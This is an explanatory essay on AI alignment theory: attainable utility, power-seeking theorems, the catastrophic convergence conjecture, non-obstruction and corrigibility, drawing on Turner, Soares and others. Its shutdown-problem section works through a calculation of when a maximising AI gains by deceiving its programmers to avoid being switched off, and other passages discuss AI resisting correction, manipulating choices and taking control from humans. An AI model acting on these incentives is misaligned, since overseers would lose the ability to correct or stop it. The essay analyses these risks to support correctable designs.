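# Power-Seeking by AI as a Loss of What Humans Can Achieve

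## What it means for humans to lose attainable utility

Attainable utility is how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current situation. The AI researcher Alex Turner developed the idea in the late 2010s, as a graduate student at Oregon State University, while looking for ways to build AI systems that do little damage. The idea is now part of a wider argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. According to that argument, an AI that gathers power reduces what humans can achieve, whatever their goals are. A "corrigible" AI, meaning one that humans can correct, is valuable because it prevents this loss.

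The idea starts from the observation that people mind an event when it means they can no longer get what they want. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else, even though the road is in the same state for everybody.

### Goals, plans and attainable utility

A goal, or payoff function, assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. A commuter's goal might assign 1 to every outcome in which she reaches the office by nine and 0 to all the others. A goal doesn't have to be sensible or selfish; a wish to see every wall in town painted blue is also a payoff function. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation that may come up. The commuter's policy might be to take the ring road unless the radio reports a jam, and in that case to take the train.

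Attainable utility (AU) is the expected payoff an agent can get for a goal, from a given situation, with the policies it is able to follow. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 to a commuter and arriving late is worth 0. If she has an 80% chance of arriving on time, her AU for that goal is 0.8. A traffic jam might cut it to 0.1, but it doesn't change the AU of a neighbour who works from home.

A person's plans can change without their AU changing. In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, another of Turner's essays, a reader gives the example of a taxi driver whose passenger names an address. The address determines what the driver does for the next half hour, but if one fare is as good as another, the driver's AU stays the same. Turner agrees, and counts only changes in how well people can get what they want.

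The words "able to follow" carry a lot of weight. Interviewed in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said it would be wrong to credit people with the power to win the lottery, even though a winning policy exists: buy the ticket with the right number. Nobody can follow that policy on purpose, because nobody knows the number. An honest account of what humans can achieve therefore has to use the plans that humans would really adopt. The human policy function, written pol, supplies them. It maps each goal a human might have to the plan that human would actually follow for it. For a goal P and a starting situation s,

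AU(P, s) = the expected value of P, starting from s, when the human follows pol(P) and the AI follows its own policy.

In this formula, the human's plan varies with her goal, while the AI's policy is fixed. If she had wanted something else, she would have acted differently, but the AI would have responded differently only if its policy depends on her actions. Because pol gives the plan the human would actually follow for each goal, it also reflects human weaknesses. A financial adviser who talks every client into the same pension, whatever the client wanted, has removed no options. The clients' AU still falls for most of the goals they might have had, because their plans no longer depend on their goals.

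An agent's AU landscape is its attainable utility (AU) plotted across many goals. Having a large sum of money raises most of the landscape, since money helps with travel, study, charity and buying blue paint, while being in prison lowers most of it.

Power, in the informal sense, is an agent's average attainable utility (AU) over some distribution of goals, where the distribution sets how much weight each goal gets. (The theorems on power-seeking use one particular formula for this average, written POWER.) Turner points out on AXRP that the French *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". An agent seeks power when it chooses actions that lead to situations where it has more power. Turner gives the example of someone with errands to run who can call a friend and ask for a lift, or call the same friend and end the friendship. After the friendly call, the person can still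 do everything they could have done after the hostile one, and can also get rides.

### Three claims about loss

"Humans lose attainable utility (AU)" can mean that human AU falls on average, for some goal, or for every goal. People easily shift between these meanings when they argue about AI. Suppose a person has three possible goals, and AU is measured from 0 to 1 (the figures are illustrative).

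| Situation | Visit a sister abroad | Finish a novel | Learn the piano | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Better pay, longer hours | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| House arrest | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Serious injury | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 |

Better pay lowers attainable utility (AU) for the novel but raises the average across goals. House arrest lowers the average but raises AU for the novel. Only the injury lowers AU for every goal on the list. If AU falls for every goal, the average falls, and if the average falls, AU falls for at least one goal, but the reverse of each implication is false.

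The average also depends on the weights. If the novel gets nine tenths of the weight and the other two goals share the rest equally, house arrest raises the person's average from about 0.35 to 0.48. A claim that human power falls therefore has to specify the goals and their weights. It also has to specify the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff for one goal doubles its contribution to the average without changing the preferences that goal represents. Saying that power falls under every possible weighting is the same as saying that AU falls for every goal, because a weighting can put all the weight on one goal.

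Taken literally, the claim that humans lose attainable utility for every goal is false of any AI. A person who is indifferent between all outcomes can't lose anything, and someone who wants exactly what the AI brings about will gain. For example, a human who wants paperclips gains if an AI turns the Earth into them.

A weaker version holds if the AI only removes options and humans always pick the best plan left to them. AU then cannot rise for any goal, because the best plan on a shortened list never beats the best plan on the full one. It falls for any goal that loses all its best plans and stays the same for the rest. Both assumptions can fail. The novelist under house arrest gains because pol is imperfect. If left free, that person would have gone out instead of writing. A capable AI may also add options by bringing about outcomes that no human could have reached alone.

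### Compared with what, and by when

A loss is a difference between two situations, so any claim of loss needs a baseline. The usual baseline is the world in which nobody switches the AI on, but this can give odd results. If another AI would have wiped out humanity next year anyway, then an AI that does it this year causes humans almost no loss relative to that baseline, at least for goals with a horizon longer than a year.

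Turner had to choose a baseline when designing agents that are penalized for departing from what would happen if they did nothing. On the AXRP podcast, the host, Daniel Filan, raised an example from the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna's work. A robot opens the front door to go to a shop, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will wreck the inside of the house, including a vase. The robot caused the loss of the vase if the baseline is a world in which it never moved. But if the baseline is doing nothing *from now on*, the door is already open, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the robot is penalized for shutting the door. Turner did not have a clean solution. Some environments don't even have an option of doing nothing. For example, an agent that must move down a branching tree closes off branches with every step.

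The door also shows why the time horizon matters. One second after it opens, the vase is intact and nobody has lost anything, but ten minutes later the vase is broken. Looking further ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because it requires an assumption about what the robot does in the meantime. As Turner noted, if the forecast assumes that the robot opens the door and then stands still, the robot is penalized for a breakage that its actual plan of opening and then closing the door would have avoided.

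The choice of time horizon matters more when an AI is deployed in the world. An AI that is useful to everyone for a year, but uses that year to make itself impossible to remove, raises humans' attainable utility over twelve months and may ruin it over twenty years. But the longer the horizon, the more the baseline depends on guesses about what other people and other AIs would have done.

### Corrigibility, and why a system might resist correction

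A corrigible AI lets humans correct it and does not manipulate them. Both conditions are necessary, because an off switch is of little use if the AI can talk its owners out of wanting to use it. On AXRP, Turner therefore separates "off switch corrigibility" from the absence of manipulation. A corrigible AI can still behave badly. For example, a delivery robot that drives terribly is corrigible if it stops whenever someone presses its button and never tries to prevent them from pressing it.

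*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the concept to the technical literature, sets more requirements. A corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, in which a corrigible goal is one that allows changes requested through designated channels.

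Soares and colleagues argue that a machine need not wish to survive in order to resist being changed. If a system maximises some payoff function U and its programmers want to replace U with something better, the system evaluates the replacement using U, the only standard it has. A future in which it stops pursuing U usually scores worse by that standard. Information that the programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't change this evaluation.

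Shutdown is the simplest case, and a small calculation based on their model brings out the incentive. Let a system value its finished task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and let the chance that the programmers press the button be one half. If it leaves the matter alone, it can expect 5. Suppose it can instead deceive the programmers, at a cost of 1 to its task, and so reduce the chance of a press to one tenth. It can then expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and a maximiser deceives. In general deception pays when

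δ(v − c) > pχ,

where δ is the added chance of staying on, v the value of the task once the system has paid for the deception, c the value it puts on being shut down, p the chance of staying on without deception, and χ the cost. In the example, 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 is well above 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The obvious remedy is to raise c, so that the system has no reason to avoid being shut down. At c = 10, the system no longer gains from deception. But at c = 20, it would do better by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers press the button. Balancing the two cases removes the incentive in this small example, but Soares and colleagues found no design that met all of their requirements.

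This argument establishes a reason to resist for a system with only one goal. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the strong versions of these arguments, objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that real systems may have many goals. Respect for human preferences could be among them and could outweigh self-preservation. Preferences can also depend on requests, as with Thorstad's dog, which likes eating foul things off the pavement but drops them when asked. Whether an AI has reason to resist therefore depends on its goals, which the general argument does not specify.

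### The argument in four links

With these terms the thesis comes apart into four links:

1. Many AIs would seek power.
2. An AI's gain in power is a human loss.
3. The loss falls across human goals.
4. A corrigible AI avoids it.

Turner conjectures that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. This catastrophic convergence conjecture draws on links 1 to 3.

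**Link 1** covers resistance to shutdown as well as the pursuit of money or computers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts self-preservation, resources, information and better cognition as forms of power, including self-preservation because a system that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything. Theorems can establish the share of goals for which the best policy keeps options open, but this does not establish what an AI would do. Thorstad (2026) illustrates the gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. The theorems bear most directly on the first claim. The relevant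 evidence for the second is the behaviour of trained systems, especially language models, and no test to date has shown them pursuing power to anywhere near the degree described in the third.

**Link 2** is not true by definition. On AXRP, Filan observed that someone who invents the computer and sells it to others ends up with more power, and so do the buyers. Turner replied that because power is useful to nearly everyone, people already compete for it, so many of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain more will involve taking it from someone. Game theory can settle the question for games with given payoffs. In gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, researchers can compute the AU of both parties and see whether one falls as the other rises. Neither method can determine which kind of game the real world resembles, which is an empirical question.

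**Link 3** requires evidence about many goals at once, including goals that nobody in the study holds. Gridworld researchers can provide this by sampling goals at random, but how informative the results are depends on whether the sampled goals resemble anything people want. Studies of people using language models involve real goals, but only a few per person. Conceptual analysis matters most for this link because it determines which of the three claims of loss is at issue.

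**Link 4** first needs a definition strict enough to support proofs. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user. They also analyse non-obstruction, the property that switching the AI on does not lower human AU for any goal in a stated set. Such proofs apply to any system that meets the definition, but only experiments can show whether a trained system does. People's behaviour needs testing too, because an off switch protects AU only if pol, the plan people would really follow, has them press it in time.

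## The argument from AI power to human loss, and why it motivates corrigibility

The first three links come from *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), an essay that Turner posted on the forum LessWrong under a username. The essay summarizes them in one sentence: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." The case for this conjecture (CCC) is conceptual. It relies on definitions, thought experiments and appeals to what a capable agent would have reason to do, with some support from theorems about single agents that seek power. At the end of the series that includes the essay, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

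The "goals" in the sentence are reward functions, which researchers use to define or train an agent. Turner calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what humans want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it remains optimal for the goal as the agent cares more and more about the future. This is a demanding standard, since one disastrous optimal policy among many good ones makes the goal unaligned. Turner calls this "impact alignment", which concerns what the AI does to people, regardless of what it was trying to do. "Intent alignment", by contrast, is an honest effort to find out what people want and bring it about.

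The conjecture covers a single capable AI acting in the real world, or in another complicated environment with other agents. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is therefore not a counterexample. Turner also sets aside the harm that many AIs might do together when different people deploy them side by side.

### Catastrophes that almost anyone would mind

In Turner's sense, something is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An "objective" catastrophe does this to many agents with different goals. For example, a large enough asteroid strike would leave humans, AIs and trout unable to survive on Earth, and would also prevent any agent from building red cubes there. By contrast, the first tying of a shoe was a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied one, but it didn't stop agents with other goals from getting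 what they want.

The argument works only if human catastrophes are mostly objective. If some harmless-looking event could ruin everything humans care about, an AI could be catastrophic for them without taking any power. Human values do look fragile in one respect. A designer who specified nearly all of them but forgot boredom might get a future of one pleasant experience repeated forever. TurnTrout replies that human attainable utility (AU) is less fragile than the values themselves. As long as people have energy, time, workers and competence, they can build something good, because good things in one place add to good things elsewhere, and because people mostly care more about the state of the universe than about its exact history.

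Martín Soto, who commented on the essay about three years later, doubted the point about history. People regret the Holocaust so deeply, Soto argued, that the loss may outweigh a great deal of later good. But Soto also thought that such a loss is counted in the same total as everything else. On that view, people who keep control of the future can still improve it, which is what the conjecture requires.

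### From an AI's incentives to human loss

TurnTrout derives the CCC from two sub-claims:

1. If humans still have control over the future, their long-term AU is still reasonably high.
2. Realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control from humans only in order to gain power for its own goal.

The first sub-claim is that a catastrophe for humans means that humans have lost control. The second is that an agent is seeking power if its optimal policy takes that control away. Turner was "fairly sure" of the second and offered less in defence of the first, which assumes that humans won't cause a catastrophe while still in control.

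An agent that wants something unrelated to humans, such as paperclips, could still take power from them. Turner's simplest illustration is a settlement you have built. A stranger seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The stranger could still give the land back, but you can no longer get it yourself. Similarly, an AI might be able to bring about a good human future and never do it.

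In a second example, two agents, Ogre and Giant, have the same reward function, which rewards each of them for gaining power. Agents with the same reward function can still compete. Two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee will compete for the pot, because each is rewarded only for the coffee it drinks itself. Now suppose Ogre and Giant have both gathered as much power as they can while the other is around. Most of the goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant is guarding some of them. Ogre could do better at many of those goals without Giant, so it still gains by dethroning Giant. Few agents want power for its own sake, but TurnTrout holds that the same reasoning applies to agents that want something else, since they need the same resources.

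The example is persuasive about resources that only one party can use, but less so when Giant is useful to Ogre. If Giant grew Ogre's food or made its tools, Ogre would lose that help by dethroning Giant, and would benefit overall only if what it gained was worth more. Turner later wrote that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the agent's environment, and theorems on constant-sum games make one such dependence exact.

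Turner also acknowledges exceptions to the conjecture. A reward function for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy is unaligned, because it doesn't do what people want, but it isn't catastrophic. (A commenter called Pattern pointed out that it could become catastrophic in an asteroid defence system.) An "evil" reward function that values harm to humans has a catastrophic optimal policy, though power is not the reason for the harm. An AI that mismanages a power grid might also set off a nuclear war by accident. The CCC doesn't cover such accidents, which serve no goal, because it is about what makes a catastrophic policy *optimal* for an agent.

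The conjecture's wording is also a problem. In the comments on Turner's essay, Joe Collman compared it to the sentence "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen." That sentence is true, but it doesn't imply that people with oxygen would survive on the moon, where other things would kill them. Similarly, the conjecture as worded doesn't imply that an AI without power-seeking incentives would be safe. Collman suggested replacing it with the stronger claim Turner seemed to mean, that when the optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. He worried that readers would accept the weaker wording and then draw conclusions that only the stronger claim supports. The worry is fair, because the case for corrigibility uses the stronger claim.

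Turner has since added a warning to the essay, which treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Turner now considers this a serious misconception, because reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. The CCC therefore describes ideal maximisers, and how well it describes a trained AI depends on what training produces.

### Non-obstruction

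Later in 2020 Turner approached the matter from the human side and asked what it would take for people to lose nothing by switching an AI on. Let S be a set of goals. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

AU(P, on) ≥ AU(P, off) for every goal P in S.

Here "on" means that humans have activated the AI, and "off" means that they haven't. In both situations the human follows pol(P), the plan she would actually follow if P were her goal. The definition doesn't refer to what the AI wants or intends, so it applies equally to a calculator or a decision to hire someone. Turner counts calculators and the AI systems of 2020 as non-obstructive for the goals of painting cars green, hoarding pebbles and eating cake.

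A few qualifications keep the definition from failing on trivial grounds. Turner allows a very small decrease in AU and measures AU over a reasonable period, such as a year. The condition should also hold at every later point in the game after activation, or an AI could pass at the start and obstruct people afterwards. S also has to leave out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which any AI obstructs.

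The impact of the AI on a goal is the difference AU(P, on) − AU(P, off), and Turner grades alignment accordingly.

| Grade, for a goal P | Condition |
|---|---|
| Maximally impact aligned | AU(P, on) is the highest that any AI policy could give |
| Impact aligned | AU(P, on) > AU(P, off) |
| Non-obstructive | AU(P, on) ≥ AU(P, off) |
| Impact unaligned | AU(P, on) < AU(P, off) |
| Maximally impact unaligned | AU(P, on) is the lowest that any AI policy could give |

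Non-obstruction is therefore a weak form of alignment. The set S makes it more demanding, because a single AI policy has to meet the condition for many goals, including goals that the human doesn't have.

### The breakfast game

Turner explains the idea with a small game about breakfast. If the human leaves the AI off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses, and it can also produce pancakes, which the human can't reach on her own. Suppose she may have any of three goals, with these payoffs for pancakes, donuts and dogs in that order (the numbers are constructed for illustration):

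- Goal A: 1, 0.5, 0
- Goal B: 0, 1, 0.5
- Goal C: 0.2, 0, 1

When the AI is off, she picks donuts if her goal is A or B, and dogs if it is C. The table shows her attainable utility (AU) for each goal and her power, which is the unweighted average of those AUs.

| Situation | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| AI forces pancakes | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
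| AI forces donuts | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AI forces dogs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI lets her choose among all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An AI that forces pancakes cuts her power by more than half, although it doubles her AU if she has goal A. It is maximally aligned with A, maximally unaligned with B, and merely unaligned with C, because donuts would have been worse for C. Forced pancakes would instead raise her average AU if A had more than about 64% of the weight and B and C shared the rest equally. Her power falls under most weightings of the goals, and her AU for B and C falls regardless of the weighting.

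Turner admits that the original game is unfair to the AI. Its move ends the game, so whatever it serves, it obstructs a human who would have preferred another dish. Once the human presses the switch, her preferences no longer affect the outcome, and she gets the right breakfast only if the designers programmed it. The last row of the table requires a different game, in which the human moves again after the AI. One fixed AI policy can then serve all three goals, because the human's own policy varies with her goal. Turner describes a general version in which the human tells the AI her goal at every turn and the AI does the best thing for that goal, taking her actions into account. Such an AI could in principle be maximally aligned with the great majority of goals.

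An AI can still obstruct the human while offering her every dish. Suppose it offers all three but is so persuasive that everyone picks pancakes, whatever they wanted beforehand. The human attains 1, 0 or 0.2, depending on her goal, just as if the AI had forced her to choose pancakes. The AI has made her choice independent of her goal. The non-obstruction criterion rules this out without a definition of manipulation, which is useful because Turner doubted that anyone was yet asking the right questions about what manipulation is.

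### How non-obstruction connects to catastrophe

If an AI is non-obstructive with respect to S, its impact on every goal in S is zero or more. Any weighted average of those impacts is therefore also zero or more, so human power over S doesn't fall, whatever the weights. Turner then applies the CCC, the conjecture that catastrophes tend to come from power-seeking. An AI that is non-obstructive for a broad enough set of goals isn't taking power from humans, so it is probably not catastrophic.

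This inference needs the CCC only when nobody knows whether S contains the goal that humans really have. If S does contain it, non-obstruction already implies that AU for that goal hasn't fallen. If it might not, the CCC helps because catastrophes that come about through losses of power should harm many goals at once. An AI that leaves a thousand varied goals unharmed is therefore unlikely to have ruined just the one that people care about. This is a reasonable inference, but it is subject to the same 30% doubt as the CCC and requires Collman's stronger wording. It also requires the goals in S to depend on roughly the same resources and freedoms as the real one. If S contained only goals about arranging pebbles, for example, leaving them all unharmed would be poor evidence that the AI hadn't harmed human friendship.

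In the comments under TurnTrout's essay, Andrew Jacob Sauer suggested that "catastrophe" there really means taking control away from humans, which seems bound to happen even if a friendly AI takes over. Turner answered that a powerful agent which helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. In the later framework, though, Turner counts a dictator AI aligned with humanity's initial values as obstructive for most goals. The two statements are consistent because the first is about the goal a human actually has and the second is about the range of goals she might have. In the breakfast game, an AI that forces pancakes is good for a human who has goal A, but it lowers her average over the three goals from 0.83 to 0.40.

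Turner argues that a person should mind losing the ability to get breakfasts she doesn't want, because she or the AI's designers may be wrong about what she wants.

### The paperclip spike

Turner draws the human AU landscape with the AI off as a fairly level line, reasoning that people can do many different things moderately well if they try. An AI that maximises paperclips lowers the line to near zero, except for a tall spike at paperclips. A human who wants paperclips gains, so it isn't literally true that humans lose "whatever their goals".

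The breakfast game also shows where spikes come from. If humans choose well for themselves, a person gains only from an imposed outcome that humans couldn't have reached alone, such as pancakes for goal A. If the AI imposes donuts or dogs, nobody gains, and either dish leaves somebody worse off. Two people with opposite preferences can both lose from the same imposed outcome. Forced pancakes are a loss for goal C, and also for someone with exactly the reverse goal, whose payoffs are −0.2 for pancakes, 0 for donuts and −1 for dogs. That person would have chosen donuts and attained 0, but gets −0.2 instead.

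Spikes can appear at common goals as well as eccentric ones. Sauer observed that an asteroid strike would prevent torture, and would achieve most other goals of the form "let this never happen". Many people care about preventing torture, so a catastrophe that ends everything would achieve one part of what they want while destroying the rest. Sauer also pointed out that a paperclip maximiser would be far better than an AI that values harming humans. If those were the only two options, it would be right to release the paperclip maximiser, even though that would make a catastrophe certain. Turner agreed, and said that "catastrophe" isn't meant to refer to the worst possible outcome.

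Turner suspects that most policies that are optimal for some reward produce a spiky landscape. On AXRP (2021), he explained that an agent that uses a fixed rule to pick the best outcome it could bring about will choose a non-catastrophic one under only a very small set of rules. The designers have to find a rule in that set, and it has to keep the human's attainable utility (AU) high. A high AU for the AI itself does not help, as in the case of the settlement.

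The height of the spike and the depth of the losses around it also depend on the humans. If people were far more intelligent than anyone alive today, switching on a very capable paperclip maximiser might change little, because they could work around it. The gap in capability between the AI's policy and pol flattens the rest of the landscape.

Some losses of human AU are welcome. Turner imagines an AI that helps with most goals but refuses to let anyone pursue torture. Most people would be glad of that, even though it lowers torturers' AU. The defensible claim is therefore that a power-seeking AI lowers human AU for nearly all goals in a specified set, relative to a specified baseline.

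### Why corrigibility helps

Turner regards corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction. An AI's policy can produce good outcomes across many possible human goals only if those outcomes depend on which goal the human has, and only the human knows that. The designers can try to guess the goal and build their guess into the AI, or they can leave the human able to steer it.

The breakfast game allows a comparison. Suppose the designers guess the human's goal, the AI then imposes the best dish for that guess, and wrong guesses fall equally on the two other goals. If the designers guess right with probability q, the human's AU averages

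0.2 + 0.8q

over the three goals. To match the 0.83 that she gets with the AI off, they need to be right about 79% of the time. Now suppose that the AI asks and obeys, and that the human names her goal correctly with probability r, with her mistakes spread in the same way. Her average is 0.2 + 0.8r. Deferring to her is therefore better whenever r is larger than q, that is, whenever she is more reliable about her own goal than her designers are. Turner thinks that this is far more likely than not. It would cease to hold if the AI manipulated her answers.

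Being able to correct the AI also gives people more than one attempt. If the first version is slightly wrong, they can fix it, provided that no one else's AI causes trouble in the meantime. Turner said on AXRP that if the human can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, the human's AU for her true goal can drop only so far. This limit holds only if what the robot can achieve is a fair guide to what the human can achieve. Turner noted that this isn't always so, since a robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than any person.

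But corrigibility doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. An AI might be willing to accept correction but act too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Turner also imagines an AI that hurts one random person each day, otherwise does nothing, and never resists being switched off. Its effect on human AU depends on how quickly someone switches it off.

Non-obstruction doesn't guarantee corrigibility either. An AI could go into hiding, compensate people for the little energy it uses, and destroy itself once humans have built a better AI. Nobody could correct this AI, but it would leave no one worse off. A more attractive example is an AI that never lets people modify it, but greatly increases what they can do and then leaves the future to them. Turner thinks it would be odd to complain that this AI is incorrigible. If humans could see the whole AU landscape in advance, they could confidently switch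 on such an AI and wouldn't need to correct it. They can't see it, so Turner recommends building an AI that people can modify, to be safe.

Stricter conditions on the AI give a stronger guarantee. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI will not, in expectation, harm the human on balance if it obeys her shutdown requests, ensures that she issues them whenever she needs to, and lets her shut it down without loss.

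### Objections and Turner's replies

Forum readers most strongly criticized pol, the human policy function. In a long reply to Turner, one critic argued that the definition goes wrong whether one assumes that people are good at pursuing their goals or admits that they aren't.

If the definition of non-obstruction assumes that humans never make mistakes, an AI could count as non-obstructive even if humans do very well under its policy when they make no mistakes and terribly when they make one. A critic compared this to an AI that leaves people on a knife-edge between chasms and blames them for falling.

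If pol includes real human mistakes, ordinary help can count as obstruction. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan happens to be excellent for Q but poor for P. An AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Most people in this position would want to hear about it, but telling them would lower their AU for Q by 1%, so a strictly non-obstructive AI has to keep quiet. More generally, under the rule, a gain of 1 for a single goal is better than a loss of 1 for that goal and gains of 10 for all the others. The critic first proposed comparing against humans who know everything the AI knows, but later dropped this because real humans with the AI switched off would not know those things.

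In conversation, the two agreed that this is a real problem, and Turner suggested a margin. For example, the AI must leave people with at least 98% of the AU they would have had without the AI, for each goal. The plan that is 99% as good for Q then passes. The margin also allows humanity to spend a long time thinking before committing to anything, if little is lost by waiting. It doesn't help when the sacrifice is large, and neither of them had a rule for choosing the size of the margin.

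Turner's more general reply is that non-obstruction is a way of understanding what people want from corrigibility, not an instruction for an AI to follow. It is no more a method for building safe AI than Kepler's laws are a method for reaching the moon. Nobody can write down pol anyway, and if people pursue their goals very badly, a corrigible AI won't save them either. This answers the objection that non-obstruction would make a bad specification. A weaker objection remains: an AI can satisfy the definition and still withhold something people would have wanted, so the definition doesn't capture everything good about a correctable AI.

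The same critic also doubted that the human landscape is level. Humans will probably become very powerful with or without this particular AI, and they may use that power to pursue the wrong goal. The critic's example is a world that someone has hastily optimised into a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. If humans would end up there by default, the off-world landscape has a spike at that goal. An AI that is non-obstructive for that goal must then serve the enthusiasts at least as well as the default would. It may even have to lock in their utopia early, because it predicts that people would otherwise change their minds.

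Turner disagreed about the default. The landscape records how well people would do at each goal if they had it and tried their hardest, not how good the expected future is for that goal. Turner expects people to find reasonable plans for most goals, so the line would be fairly level without the AI. The critic answered that people could try their hardest for many different goals and still release the same badly aimed AI by mistake. Another reader thought such errors might be about equally likely for every goal, which would leave the line level. When a reader proposed that people tell the AI that their goals aren't on a spike, the critic objected that this would be a claim about human competence, which people can't vouch for. The dispute is about the first sub-claim behind the CCC, that humans who keep control will do reasonably well, and it depends on a forecast about people that neither side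 could support with data.

With the "off" baseline, an AI that kills everyone may again count as non-obstructive if the world is doomed anyway. A friendly AI might count as obstructive because switching it on happens to set off a nuclear explosion through a long chain of chance events. Turner said both results arise because the definition measures actual impact and ignores intent, and he called a world already doomed by a second AI a silly baseline for this kind of analysis. The critic asked what baseline to use instead. "No powerful optimiser ever exists" isn't a clear alternative, since generations of improved and closely connected humans might themselves become one. The critic thought it would be simpler to name a moderate level of AU for each goal and require the AI to exceed it.

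Having several AIs makes matters worse. A non-obstructive AI might let someone build a second AI that serves a narrow set of goals. If the second AI makes irreversible changes that favour those goals, the first can't counteract them without obstructing the goals. Turner accepted that a group of non-obstructive agents may together produce a bad outcome, and compared non-obstruction to other properties that a whole need not share with its parts. The argument for corrigibility is therefore strongest when there is a single dominant AI, which is also the situation the CCC covers.

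Finally, people may not have payoff functions. Turner called the assumption that they do unrealistic from the start, and on AXRP he doubted that pursuing a fixed objective describes humans well. One can always invent an objective that fits, such as a payoff of 1 if history goes exactly as it did and 0 otherwise, but this explains nothing. If a person's goal isn't fixed, there may be no definite answer to whether an AI has lowered her AU or changed what she wants. Turner conceded that without the assumption, non-obstruction may stop making sense as a measure of impact, and people would then have to rely on the AI's intention not to get in their way.

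## Theorems on whether a single agent seeks power

Most of the mathematics behind the argument concerns link 1, the claim that many AIs would seek power. The main theorems describe an agent that is alone in its world and pursues its goal perfectly. For most goals, such an agent does best if it stays switched on and keeps its options open, though "most" needs careful definition. Later theorems don't assume that the agent pursues its goal perfectly. Philosophers disagree about how much the theorems imply about real AI systems.

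### A formula for power

The theorems use Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The agent receives R(s) for every time step it spends in state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, and researchers often use one to represent shutdown.

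Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's POWER in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect from s if its goal is R. This is its attainable utility (AU) for R, assuming that it finds the best policy.
- R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. It comes off the total because the agent can no longer do anything about it.
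- E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. The choice matters: if all the weight is on the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER of all.
- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total. The discounts on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this factor turns a total into an average reward per step. Without it, POWER would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

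Suppose an agent has two actions. The first shuts it down permanently, and the second takes it to a junction where it can move to any of three terminal states. Let each state's reward be drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2 over the possible goals, so the shutdown state has POWER 1/2. At the junction, the agent picks the terminal state with the highest reward. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the highest averages 3/4. The junction therefore has POWER 3/4, and the second action seeks more power than the first.

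If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the single step at the junction doesn't count, and the agent should avoid shutdown unless shutdown has the highest reward of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action, which keeps options open, is optimal with probability 3/4. This matches the POWER figure only by a coincidence of the uniform distribution. The probability comes from counting outcomes, so it would be the same for four independent draws from any continuous distribution.

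The formula counts every policy that exists, including ones the agent has no way to identify, such as buying the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version based on the policies the agent would actually follow, as pol does for humans. In their example, an agent can go left, where there are two final outcomes, or right, where there are three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one exact action, out of more actions than any agent could try. With uniform rewards, an all-knowing agent has POWER 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has found only the easy outcome on the right has POWER 1/2 there, so it gains more power by going left.

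### What "most reward functions" means

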